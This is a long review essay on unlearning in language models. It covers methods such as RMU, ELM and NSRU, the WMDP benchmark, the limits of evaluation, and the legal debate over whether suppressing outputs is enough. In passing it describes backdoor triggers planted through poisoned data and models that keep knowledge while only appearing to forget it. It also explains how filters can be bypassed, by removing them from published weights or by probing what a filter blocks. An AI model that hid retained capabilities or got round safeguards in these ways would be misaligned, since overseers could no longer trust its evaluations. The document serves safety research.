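The forget set doesn't determine which concept the model should lose. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a "ripple effect", which other researchers reported in 2024. A model trained to unlearn the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb. The method removed too much if the concept was theft, but worked as intended if the concept was giving harmful instructions. The forget set could be the same in both cases, so somebody has to state the concept separately.

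S-full is hard to assemble even after the concept has been stated. A virology textbook may contain one dangerous paragraph among eight hundred harmless pages. Putting the whole book in S-full would leave the reference model with too little knowledge of ordinary virology. To include only the paragraph, someone would have to find every such paragraph in trillions of words and decide whether to include the many that are dangerous only in combination.

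The definition excludes very general capabilities, which matters for language models too. A model may be useful to an attacker partly because of a general ability to plan an experiment or work out why it failed, which the model can learn from almost any technical writing. A developer who wants to remove this ability can't use S-full even as a thought experiment.

Allouah and colleagues proposed a definition in 2026 that doesn't require a set of documents to remove. They start from two probability distributions, one for the material to remove and one for the material to keep, and look for a new data distribution that is far from the first and close to the second. Someone still has to describe the two distributions, and for pathogens that isn't obviously easier than deciding which documents belong to the concept.

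Researchers rarely have a reference model to compare with, so they test their model with questions about the concept before and after unlearning. They hope that its accuracy falls to the level of guessing while its accuracy on everything else stays the same.

### Replacing Harry Potter with generic text

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes an early attempt to remove a whole subject, the Harry Potter books, from a language model, the chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B. Eldan and Russinovich rejected gradient ascent because penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" after "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is'" would mostly teach it something false about the words "my name is". And in a sentence that names Harry's two best friends, making "Ron" less likely would just make "Hermione" the top prediction.

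The model needs something else to predict in place of the concept. Eldan and Russinovich used two methods to estimate what a model that had never trained on the books would predict at each point in the text.

For the first estimate, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. They call this copy the reinforced model. Tokens that it scores higher than the original model does are probably connected with Harry Potter, so they subtracted the increase:

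v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of scores, one for every possible next token, and α was 5. The formula fails when the original model already scores "Ron" so high that more training hardly raises the score. It also fails when the extra training raises the score for "Hermione" and lowers the score for "Ron", because subtracting the increase then leaves "Ron" with the highest score.

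For the second estimate, they had GPT-4 extract about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They made these substitutions in the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. They then combined the two estimates and fine-tuned the model to give the generic predictions after the unaltered text, so that it learned to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would for any boy with an ordinary name. This took about 150 training steps and one hour on a single GPU, compared with 184,000 GPU-hours for pretraining.

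Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's familiarity with the books using 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of them. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, where zero means no sign of familiarity. General ability declined slightly. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 55.7% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and from 44.0% to 41.4% on a set of difficult science questions. When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

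After unlearning, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked to name fictional schools. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Eldan and Russinovich say they want to imitate retraining without the books, which is data unlearning, and a model that never trained on the books could have learned about Hogwarts from Wikipedia. They even describe forgetting the Wikipedia article as an unwanted side effect that further training could repair. But they added a million tokens of generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries to the text of the books, and they tested for knowledge of Harry Potter from any source. Their data and tests suit concept unlearning much better than data unlearning.

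The method worked less well as concept unlearning than one would expect from the familiarity score. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues gave the same model four-option multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, on which guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 66.4%, and Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned version scored 58.6%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the proportion of answers it knew fell only from 55% to 45%. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that merely asking in Russian brought the facts back.

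Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their technique would carry over to textbooks and other non-fiction, which contain fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. Their doubt seems justified, because a story still makes sense when its names are replaced with Jon and the Mystic Academy, but no harmless invented word can replace a laboratory technique and leave a paragraph the model could usefully learn from.

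### A public stand-in for dangerous knowledge

To remove dangerous knowledge, researchers need to measure it, but publishing a test made of dangerous facts would help the people they are worried about. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is an attempt to avoid this problem. It has 3,668 four-option questions according to the published abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark*, or 4,157 according to another version of the paper, and cost over $200,000 to develop.

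Academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models describing the stages an attacker must go through, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team removed anything an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check the biology and chemistry questions, and took legal advice on export controls.

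Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels. General biology, such as the fact that mitochondria provide a cell with energy, should stay in the model. Instructions for a weapon should be in neither the model nor the WMDP test. WMDP covers the level in between, which includes specialist virology. Its questions concern precursors to the dangerous knowledge, topics close to it, or individual components of it, on the theory that a model lacking these can't supply the dangerous knowledge itself.

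They tested the theory on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, had about the same accuracy on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with an early version of their method. This is good evidence that the public questions track somewhat more dangerous ones. But the withheld questions came from the same writing process and are also multiple choice with four options. They don't measure whether the model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

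Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into a plan. They are more confident about low scores, which they think probably mean that the model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. That is reasonable if nobody has trained the model to do badly on the subject. But if a developer has fine-tuned the model to lower its score, the knowledge may still be there while the training prevents the model from using it.

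### Misdirecting the model's representations

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which operates on the model's internal calculations rather than its output. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has a representation, a list of numbers called activations, which depends on the token and the text before it. Later layers use the representation to predict the next token. RMU corrupts this representation when the text concerns the forbidden subject.

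Before training, the developer picks a random direction u and keeps it fixed. The forget loss pushes the activations towards it:

L_forget = average over x in the forget set of (1/T) Σₜ ‖M_updated(xₜ) − c·u‖²

M_updated(xₜ) is the activation of token t at one chosen layer of the model being trained, T is the number of tokens in the text, and c sets how large the activations should become. The loss is zero when every token of every text about pathogens has the same meaningless representation, c·u. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that making the activations unusually large stops later layers from processing them.

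On its own, this would wreck the model, so a retain loss holds the activations on harmless text where they were:

L_retain = average over x in the retain set of (1/T) Σₜ ‖M_updated(xₜ) − M_frozen(xₜ)‖²

M_frozen is an untouched copy of the original model. The total loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the balance between the two terms. The developer needs to update only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory. To remove two subjects, the developer alternates between them during training.

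The forget set consisted of biology papers and passages from the code-sharing website GitHub. For the retain set, Li and colleagues first collected harmless text on the same subjects, but this tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. RMU worked better with text on quite different subjects, so they used Wikipedia articles. But nothing in the training was designed to preserve harmless virology, and RMU removed some introductory virology along with the hazardous material.

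On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on the computer security questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three older methods did worse. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left biology accuracy at 43.8% and lowered MMLU accuracy to 51.2%. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the damage.

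The unlearned Zephyr-7B's score of 31.2% is still better than guessing. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), and a model that guessed on all of them would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% nineteen times in twenty. If Zephyr-7B guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, unlearning cut the share of answers it knew from about 52% to about 8%. The right score may be somewhat above 25%, though, because a model trained without any dangerous virology could still use ordinary biology to rule out some wrong options. Li and colleagues had no version of Zephyr-7B trained without that material, so their results don't show how far above 25% such a model would score.

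The generalization that Li and colleagues report is also limited. They did not train RMU on the test questions, but its biology forget set consisted of the papers that the question writers had used. The result shows that a method can generalize from papers to questions based on them. It is weaker evidence that the method would generalize to dangerous material that no one on the team had thought of.

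### Training the model to write like a novice

An RMU model may answer a question about pathogens with gibberish, whereas a model that had never trained on the subject would write fluent, vague and mistaken sentences. The random vector in RMU's loss contains no information about how to write such sentences. Gandikota and colleagues criticise earlier methods for lacking a clear target for the model's behaviour, and they try to provide one with their own method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM).

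ELM uses the model's own ability to imitate different writers. Take a passage about bioweapons and put one of two descriptions in front of it. The first, c₋, states that the author is an expert on bioweapons, and the second, c₊, that the author is a novice who knows nothing about them. The model gives different next-token probabilities in the two cases. ELM multiplies the original probability by the ratio between them:

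P_erased(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ∝ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · [P(xₜ | c₊, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / P(xₜ | c₋, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]^η

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one, and η sets the strength of the effect. Suppose only two tokens could come next, a technical term with probability 0.8 and a vague word with probability 0.2. After the expert description, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and after the novice description, they are 0.3 and 0.7. With η = 1, the value for the technical term is 0.8 × 0.3/0.9, or about 0.27, and the value for the vague word is 0.2 × 0.7/0.1, or 1.4. After rescaling, the technical term has a probability of 0.16 instead of 0.8.

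Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned the model to produce these altered probabilities without any description in front of the text. They used 5,000 short biology texts and 1,000 on computer security, and trained low-rank adapters, small sets of additional parameters, in the early layers. A retain loss kept the original probabilities on other text. Smaller models also had to be trained to continue prompts on the erased subject, or they produced nonsense. The table gives each team's reported results for its own method, as percentages before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25% on all three tests.

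| Method and model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| RMU, Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| ELM, Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| ELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
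| ELM, Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |

The two methods do about equally well on Zephyr-7B, and neither brings accuracy on biology questions quite down to chance. On the Harry Potter questions that Eldan and Russinovich's method had failed on, ELM lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 66.4% to 38.3%, while the model's MMLU score fell by less than two points.

ELM's supposed advantage is fluency. Gandikota and colleagues measured it by having a separate model judge how predictable the unlearned model's answers were, with lower scores for more natural text. On Zephyr-7B, ELM scored 10.9 and RMU 24.8. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU did better, scoring 3.0 to ELM's 7.4, but it had also removed much less there and so was less likely to produce gibberish. They admit that ELM's text is fluent but sometimes doesn't make much sense.

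A chance-level score on the target subject is informative only alongside scores on other subjects, as the experiment on the separate parts of ELM shows. Without the retain loss, ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 24.3%, closer to chance than the full method did. But it also lowered the MMLU score to 23.6%, which is about chance, so the model had lost its general knowledge as well.

ELM comes closer than RMU to the reference without S-full, because a model that had never trained on the subject would presumably write like a novice. But ELM relies on the original model's imitation of a novice, so it will preserve any expert fact that appears in that imitation. An expert can also imitate a novice without forgetting anything, so learning to write like one doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Gandikota and colleagues warn that the method could create a false sense of security if a model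 retained knowledge that their measurements missed.

### Unlearning a person as a web of facts

Yamashita and colleagues define a concept more narrowly, so that they can specify exactly what must be removed. They use knowledge triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). A concept is an entity together with every triplet in which it appears. The triplets form a graph, with entities as points and relations as lines between them, and the aim is to remove one point and all the lines attached to it.

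Yamashita and colleagues formally require that the model never supply a target triplet that the prompt doesn't already contain. If someone asks who defeated Voldemort and the model answers "Harry Potter", the question and answer together contain the triplet, so the model has failed. Because nobody can check every possible prompt, they test two cases. In *node unlearning*, the prompt describes the entity without naming it, and the model should not produce the name. In *edge unlearning*, the prompt names the entity and a relation, such as where Harry Potter studied, and the model should not produce "Hogwarts".

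Their method uses the model to generate its own forget set. The developer prompts it for facts about the target as triplets, checks each one against the original model, and discards any that seem made up. The developer converts the remaining triplets into sentences, splits each after the entity's name, and applies gradient ascent or NPO only to the second part. This makes "defeated Voldemort" less likely after "Harry Potter" without targeting the name itself. A second loss lowers the probability of whole paragraphs that the original model wrote about the target. The developer collects new triplets in every round so that each round can target facts that remain after the last.

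This method addresses the problem of the missing list, since the developer needs neither the training data nor a collection of documents about the person. Yamashita and colleagues tested it on real people from Wikipedia and on the fictitious authors in TOFU, using models that include Mistral-7B, and report that it removed the targets while preserving unrelated knowledge. However, a fact that the model never mentions when asked for triplets will not enter the forget set, even if some other question would elicit it. The requirement also concerns only outputs, so a model that still had all the facts but never produced them would meet it. The method is of little help with the pathogen problem, because Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, for future work.

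Researchers also use triplets in *model editing*, which takes a fact such as (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris) and replaces the object with another, say Rome. Triantafillou and colleagues note that editing also has to generalize, because an edited model should put "the landmark known as the Eiffel Tower" in Rome as well. But an edit succeeds when the model gives the new answer, whereas concept unlearning has no new answer and is judged against how a retrained model would turn out. Editing can correct a thousand known facts, but it can't remove facts that nobody has listed. Eldan and Russinovich's method is somewhere between the two, since it removes Harry Potter by teaching the model to say something generic in his place.

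### Editing the features that carry a concept

In the methods described so far, training determines which parameters change. *Don't Forget It!* objects that nobody can interpret the changes RMU makes, because nobody can interpret the model's weights. Several methods from 2025 try to locate the concept inside the model before removing it.

Some concept unlearning methods rely on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the activations from them. Because so few of the many features are active on any text, a single feature often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as baseball. Features that are active on text about baseball and rarely otherwise are a natural place to intervene. One option is clamping, which holds the chosen features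 at a fixed value while the model runs, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp.

*CRISP* (2025) makes the change permanent. At several layers, it selects the features that are more active on the target text than on the retain set, then fine-tunes the model to suppress them on the target text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced PISCES in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025). It uses features to locate a concept in the model's parameters and edits it out there. They warn that someone could misuse such a tool for censorship, but judge the benefits to be greater.

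*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which proposes editing the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input, compares these methods with RMU. The comparison that includes PISCES covers eight concepts: Ancient Rome, baseball, cannabis, Greek culture, gambling, golf, the Republic of Ireland and uranium. The questions were open-ended, so the chance level is close to zero.

| Accuracy on the erased concept | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
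|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| CRISP | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| RMU | 8.2 | 4.8 |

CRISP did best on the smaller model. RMU did best on the larger one, Llama-3.1-8B, but the differences there are too small to mean much with only eight concepts. So on this test, knowing which features carry a concept brought no clear advantage in removing it. The S-full definition also leaves a lot to judgment. When the concept is the Republic of Ireland, for example, someone has to decide whether the model should still know who James Joyce was.

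Neither CRISP nor PISCES comes with a proof, but an older line of research, *linear concept erasure*, does. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues described a way to alter a model's representations so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept from them. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The proof covers every such classifier, including ones that nobody has trained.

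Linear erasure doesn't rule out other ways of reading the concept from the activations. Imagine that a representation has just two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and that the concept is present when they have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum separates "present" from "absent", because each number alone carries no information about the concept. Multiplying the two numbers separates them every time. A language model's later layers aren't limited to weighted sums, so they could in principle still use a concept that has been linearly erased. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that passing such a criterion doesn't make the model match one trained without S-full.

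### The latest results on WMDP

Much of the recent research tries to improve RMU. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) points out that RMU steers the activations for every text towards the same size, c, although their original size depends on the text and the layer. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), adjusts c to each text's original activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces the random direction with one that concentrates on the dimensions most important to the forget set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies the forget loss only to directions in which activations normally vary little, on the grounds that further training easily reverses changes along the directions in which they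 vary most.

Other researchers compare their methods with RMU, but this is difficult because RMU's results evidently depend a great deal on its settings. When Gandikota and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B, biology accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 49.4%, while MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) started from a model with nearly the same scores as Li and colleagues' Zephyr-7B, but its version of RMU lowered every score to chance, including MMLU, which fell to 23.0%. Li and colleagues' version kept MMLU at 57.1%. Beating a badly tuned RMU is therefore weak evidence for a new method.

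*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids this problem by using the scores of the RMU model that Li and colleagues' group released. Its best method is SimNPO, a relative of NPO, with an added term that shapes the model's activations. It brought Zephyr-7B down to 26.0% on computer security, compared with 28.2% for the released RMU model. On a score that combines forgetting with general knowledge, however, it only roughly matched RMU, which came out nearly two years earlier (0.674 against 0.677). *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that average accuracy on biology and computer security fell from 54.6% to 35.1%, which is still ten points above chance.

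The best figures come from NSRU, the method proposed in the null-space paper. It changes the weights only in directions that have little effect on how the model processes text it should still handle well. If h is the activation on such a text and ΔW is the change to a weight matrix, ΔW·h should be close to zero, so that the layer's output barely changes. Biology accuracy fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, just inside the range expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.5%, and accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to biology fell by one point, to 63.9%. Computer security accuracy fell from 44.7% to 27.7%, and accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by three points.

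The score of 27.3% is close to what the developer asked for, on the measure researchers have used since 2024. But NSRU reaches this score by training the model to give prewritten safe responses to the questions it should no longer answer. A model with no knowledge of pathogens could score 27.3%, but so could one that has kept its knowledge and learned to respond safely whenever a question touches on pathogens.

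## The view that the purpose decides and controlling outputs may be enough

The difference between the two models matters a great deal if the developer publishes the parameters. It doesn't matter if people can use the model only through the developer's website and the safe responses never fail, because an attacker then gets nothing useful from either model. Researchers who come to unlearning from law and policy think forgetting in general also depends on the situation, and that nobody can judge whether a model has forgotten enough without asking why somebody wanted it to forget.

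Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. Some requests call for removal, some for suppression and some for both. They suspect that people who ask for unlearning often really care about the outputs.

### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do.

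Suppressing outputs is no substitute for removing data. If a training set turns out to contain child sexual abuse material, a filter may stop the model from producing more of it, but the company is still running a model that learned from illegal images. A filter also probably won't satisfy a law that explicitly requires the company to remove the data.

Removing data doesn't necessarily suppress outputs. A company can delete every document that contains someone's phone number and retrain the model, and the model may still produce the number because it learned what phone numbers look like from other documents.

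Outputs depend on the prompt as well as the model. Suppose a company retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of many similar patients. A user who types in the patient's address and a few other public facts may get a correct guess about her health. The guess exposes her even though the retrained model never trained on her records.

People can also use the same output for different purposes. An explanation of a chemical reaction may help a student pass an exam, or it may give the missing step to someone who already has the rest of a recipe for a toxic molecule.

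Finally, removal and suppression both affect things nobody meant to target. A company that stops an image generator from drawing Spiderman may also block other superheroes in similar colours and parodies of Spiderman, which copyright law often permits.

The argument depends mainly on the difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it, which is hard to dispute. The point about what people do with outputs is a weaker objection to unlearning, because it applies equally to textbooks and search engines. A model that makes an attack harder would be worth having even if it couldn't prevent one with certainty.

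### Requests defined by data and requests defined by policy

Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction based on how a request defines success. A dataset-defined request names a forget set, and the behavior of a model retrained without that set determines the answer to every further question. A policy-defined request states what the model should or shouldn't do, so someone still has to decide how far the request extends. If a company wants its model to forget Stephen King, someone must decide whether that includes his life, his novels, quotations from them, or the films based on them. If the model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

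Yoon and colleagues argue that a longer forget set might reduce vagueness but would not solve the main problem. Even a company that could list every sentence about Stephen King would be applying a rule about what its model may say, and nothing in the training data determines which rule is right.

Yoon and colleagues place most of the methods called unlearning on the policy side, including gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and Eldan and Russinovich's method, because none of these guarantees a match with a retrained model. They object to papers that promise deletion but test only whether the model stops giving the answer, not to the methods themselves. Several papers, for example, use the TOFU benchmark without its retrained reference and count a model's failure to reproduce an answer as success.

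They accept that getting a model not to answer is a valuable goal, and often a sufficient one, as long as the request is only about outputs. It isn't sufficient when the data changed the model in ways that don't show up as answers. For example, an attacker may have planted training examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. A model that refuses to repeat those examples may still react to the phrase.

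In other cases a refusal serves people better than faithful retraining would. Yoon and colleagues concede that a model trained without certain facts may make up false ones. If a stranger asks about the woman with the emails, a retrained model might invent a job or an illness for her and still match the reference perfectly. If she wants the system to say nothing about her, a refusal comes closer to that.

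### How a system withholds an answer

A developer can build suppression into the model or put it around the model. Refusal training builds it in by pairing questions on the unwanted subject with replies such as "I don't know" and fine-tuning the model to prefer those replies to the real answers. A variant called LUNAR instead moves the model's activations towards the region associated with being unable to answer.

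Other methods don't change the model's parameters. An input filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. A filter can be a list of banned phrases or another trained model, which will make mistakes. A system prompt is text that the developer adds to every conversation, such as an instruction not to discuss private individuals. It is easy to write, but Bogen and colleagues warn that such instructions are generally imprecise and may not work.

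Filters are awkward because some part of the system must be able to recognise what to block. An output filter that recognises Spiderman has probably learned from pictures of him, so a company could remove him from the image generator and still have information about him in the filter. Bogen and colleagues mention an earlier example from Facebook, which tried to stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent by asking people to upload the images they wanted blocked, so that it could recognise them.

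For the woman, this could mean that the company keeps a copy of her emails in order to hide them. It could instead store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text that is hard to turn back into the text. This would catch long passages repeated word for word, but not paraphrases. It wouldn't protect her four-digit garage code, because anyone who obtained the hash could compute the hashes of all 10,000 possible codes and find the match. An ordinary user could also find the code by asking the model to write each possible code beside her name and seeing which one the filter blocks.

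### What suppression can promise

If a developer claims only to suppress information, other people can test the claim. When the developer says "Our system will not give out this woman's address," testers can attack the system and count how often it reveals the address. The claim doesn't depend on a retrained model that nobody has built or a set of documents that nobody can list. Suppression also applies to information from any source, and the developer can often close gaps without retraining the model.

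Testers can try only some of the possible prompts, though. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 attempts of the same kind would succeed. A system that receives a million such attempts could still produce the unwanted output as many as 1,000 times. The test also doesn't show how the system would respond to kinds of prompts the testers didn't think of.

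Bogen and colleagues want courts and regulators to ask for reasonable effort rather than perfect results. If a company has removed the specified data and suppressed related outputs, a regulator might decide not to seek a massive fine when the model still produces something similar. They compare the demand for a model that does "everything but X" to computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody knows how to build a PC that runs every program except the harmful ones, and they expect the same to be true of generative models.

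All of this assumes that the developer runs the system. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filters and system prompt, which aren't part of the download. Bogen and colleagues note that developers who build on such a model can add their own filters, but an attacker has no reason to. Refusal training does come with the parameters, but so does any knowledge it left in place, and anyone who has the parameters can train them further. Suppression in a published model therefore mainly protects against people who make little effort to get around it. Someone who steals the parameters from the company's servers can also run the model without filters and train it further.

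### Privacy

The woman objects to the training itself. When the complaint is lack of consent, Bogen and colleagues think that controlling the outputs may not address it. Removing her data may be enough even if the model can still infer things about her, provided it does so from data that companies obtained with proper consent. Another person may not care how the company trained its model but want it to stop giving his address to strangers, in which case suppression suits him better.

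The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR seems to require removal, but lawyers still dispute whether it covers trained models. Even if it does, Bogen and colleagues think that deleting a whole model because one person asked would be an extreme interpretation. Regulators may nevertheless seek to have an entire model deleted, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

Even when a company clearly has a duty to remove data, it may be unclear how much it must remove. A person who wants a company to remove photographs of her might mean only those that show her alone, or also family pictures and street scenes where she is in the background. The deadline for removal may also come before the company is due to retrain a large model. California's privacy law, for example, gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90.

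Whether Article 17 applies to a model's parameters depends partly on whether they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone obtaining the personal data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant, given all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A model can fail this test even if nobody can point to the parameters where an email is stored. A filter may make extraction through a website much less likely, but it doesn't restrict someone who has downloaded the model.

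A 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union comes closer to accepting suppression. As Bogen and colleagues explain, the court required Google to remove links to pages about a person from search results on its versions for EU member states, but not on every version worldwide. Google also had to take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name. It didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its storage.

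An imperfect filter could meet the "seriously discourage" standard. But the ruling concerned a search engine, which links to pages that other people publish, and the complaint was that those pages were too easy to find. The company that has the woman's emails collected them and trained on them itself. The ruling is therefore a good precedent for hiding the man's address but a much weaker one for leaving the woman's emails in the training set.

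### Copyright

In copyright law, whether suppression is enough depends partly on whether a model's parameters can be a copy of a work. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave different answers within a week of each other.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA, which manages the rights of music authors, sued OpenAI for using the lyrics without permission in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and store no particular texts. But users could get large parts of the lyrics, almost word for word, by asking simple questions such as what a song's lyrics were. The court thought the passages were too long and complex for the match to be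 a coincidence.

On 11 November, the court decided largely in GEMA's favour. It held that memorizing the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction, and that delivering them to a user was another (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training. The court didn't require GEMA to find the lyrics in the parameters. The judges wrote that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail", as translated in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

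The court understood memorization more broadly than researchers do. It required only that the lyrics were in the training data and that the model reproduced them. The lyrics of a hit song may appear on hundreds of websites, so a model retrained without one of those pages would probably recite them just as well. By the researchers' measure, the original model has then hardly memorized that page.

The High Court of Justice in London ruled on *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of taking 12 million of its images to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, the main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by distributing the model there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it had not. She found that the model doesn't "store or reproduce any Copyright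 Works" (quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images over copyright*). Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, adds that on the evidence the weights never contained infringing copies.

The Munich and London rulings conflict on how to think about parameters, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents them as a direct contradiction. But the courts also considered different evidence and applied different laws. The Munich court had seen the model output lyrics almost intact. The London court was interpreting a British statute on imported copies, and Getty had dropped its claim about the model's outputs. A model could hold a copy of a short, famous lyric without holding copies of 12 million photographs, so each court could be right about the model it examined.

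Getty says it dropped its outputs claim because Stability agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about, a small example of suppression as a remedy. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* doubts that this was the main reason, since blocking a limited number of prompts seems a poor victory.

Both rulings went to appeal. Preiss and Hersey reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had decided to challenge the Munich judgment (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*). According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026), OpenAI argues that the court misunderstood how the company's models work, because they keep no copies that anyone could simply retrieve.

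In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal that December. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she calls the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model a novel point "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She also had the order state that Getty had abandoned its claims of primary infringement, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing the following year.

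The Munich court took the same approach in a second case in July 2026, when it decided that Suno, whose system generates music, must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court found four infringements, including memorization in the model, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording to save space but still holds a copy of the song.

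If the Munich reasoning stands, an output filter would stop a system from showing lyrics to users but would leave the copy in the parameters, so the company would need a model from which nobody could get the lyrics. If the London reasoning stands, a company that trained its model abroad has much more to gain from controlling outputs. American courts may focus on outputs too. According to Taylor Wessing, the court in Kadrey v. Meta didn't ask whether the weights were copies. It treated memorization only as a risk that the model would repeat books and so harm their market, and it found little proof of that.

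Even where only outputs count, a company can't rely on a filter to apply copyright law. Infringement in the United States depends on whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, and Bogen and colleagues point out that there is no formula for this. The same picture of Mickey Mouse may be lawful in a parody but unlawful on a lunch box, and a filter generally has no information about where the user will put it.

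They also argue that retraining a model without an artist's work can't prove whether the original model copied from her. A company might show that the retrained model still produces something similar, but other copies of her work, or pictures derived from it, may remain in the data. An artist who shows that the retrained model produces something different hasn't proved copying either, because two training runs on identical data can also give different outputs.

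### Safety

Some dangerous information is fairly easy to identify. Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of data that a developer might reasonably leave out. Most of the difficulty comes from harmless facts that become dangerous in combination. Someone can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, but few people would want a general-purpose model without that knowledge.

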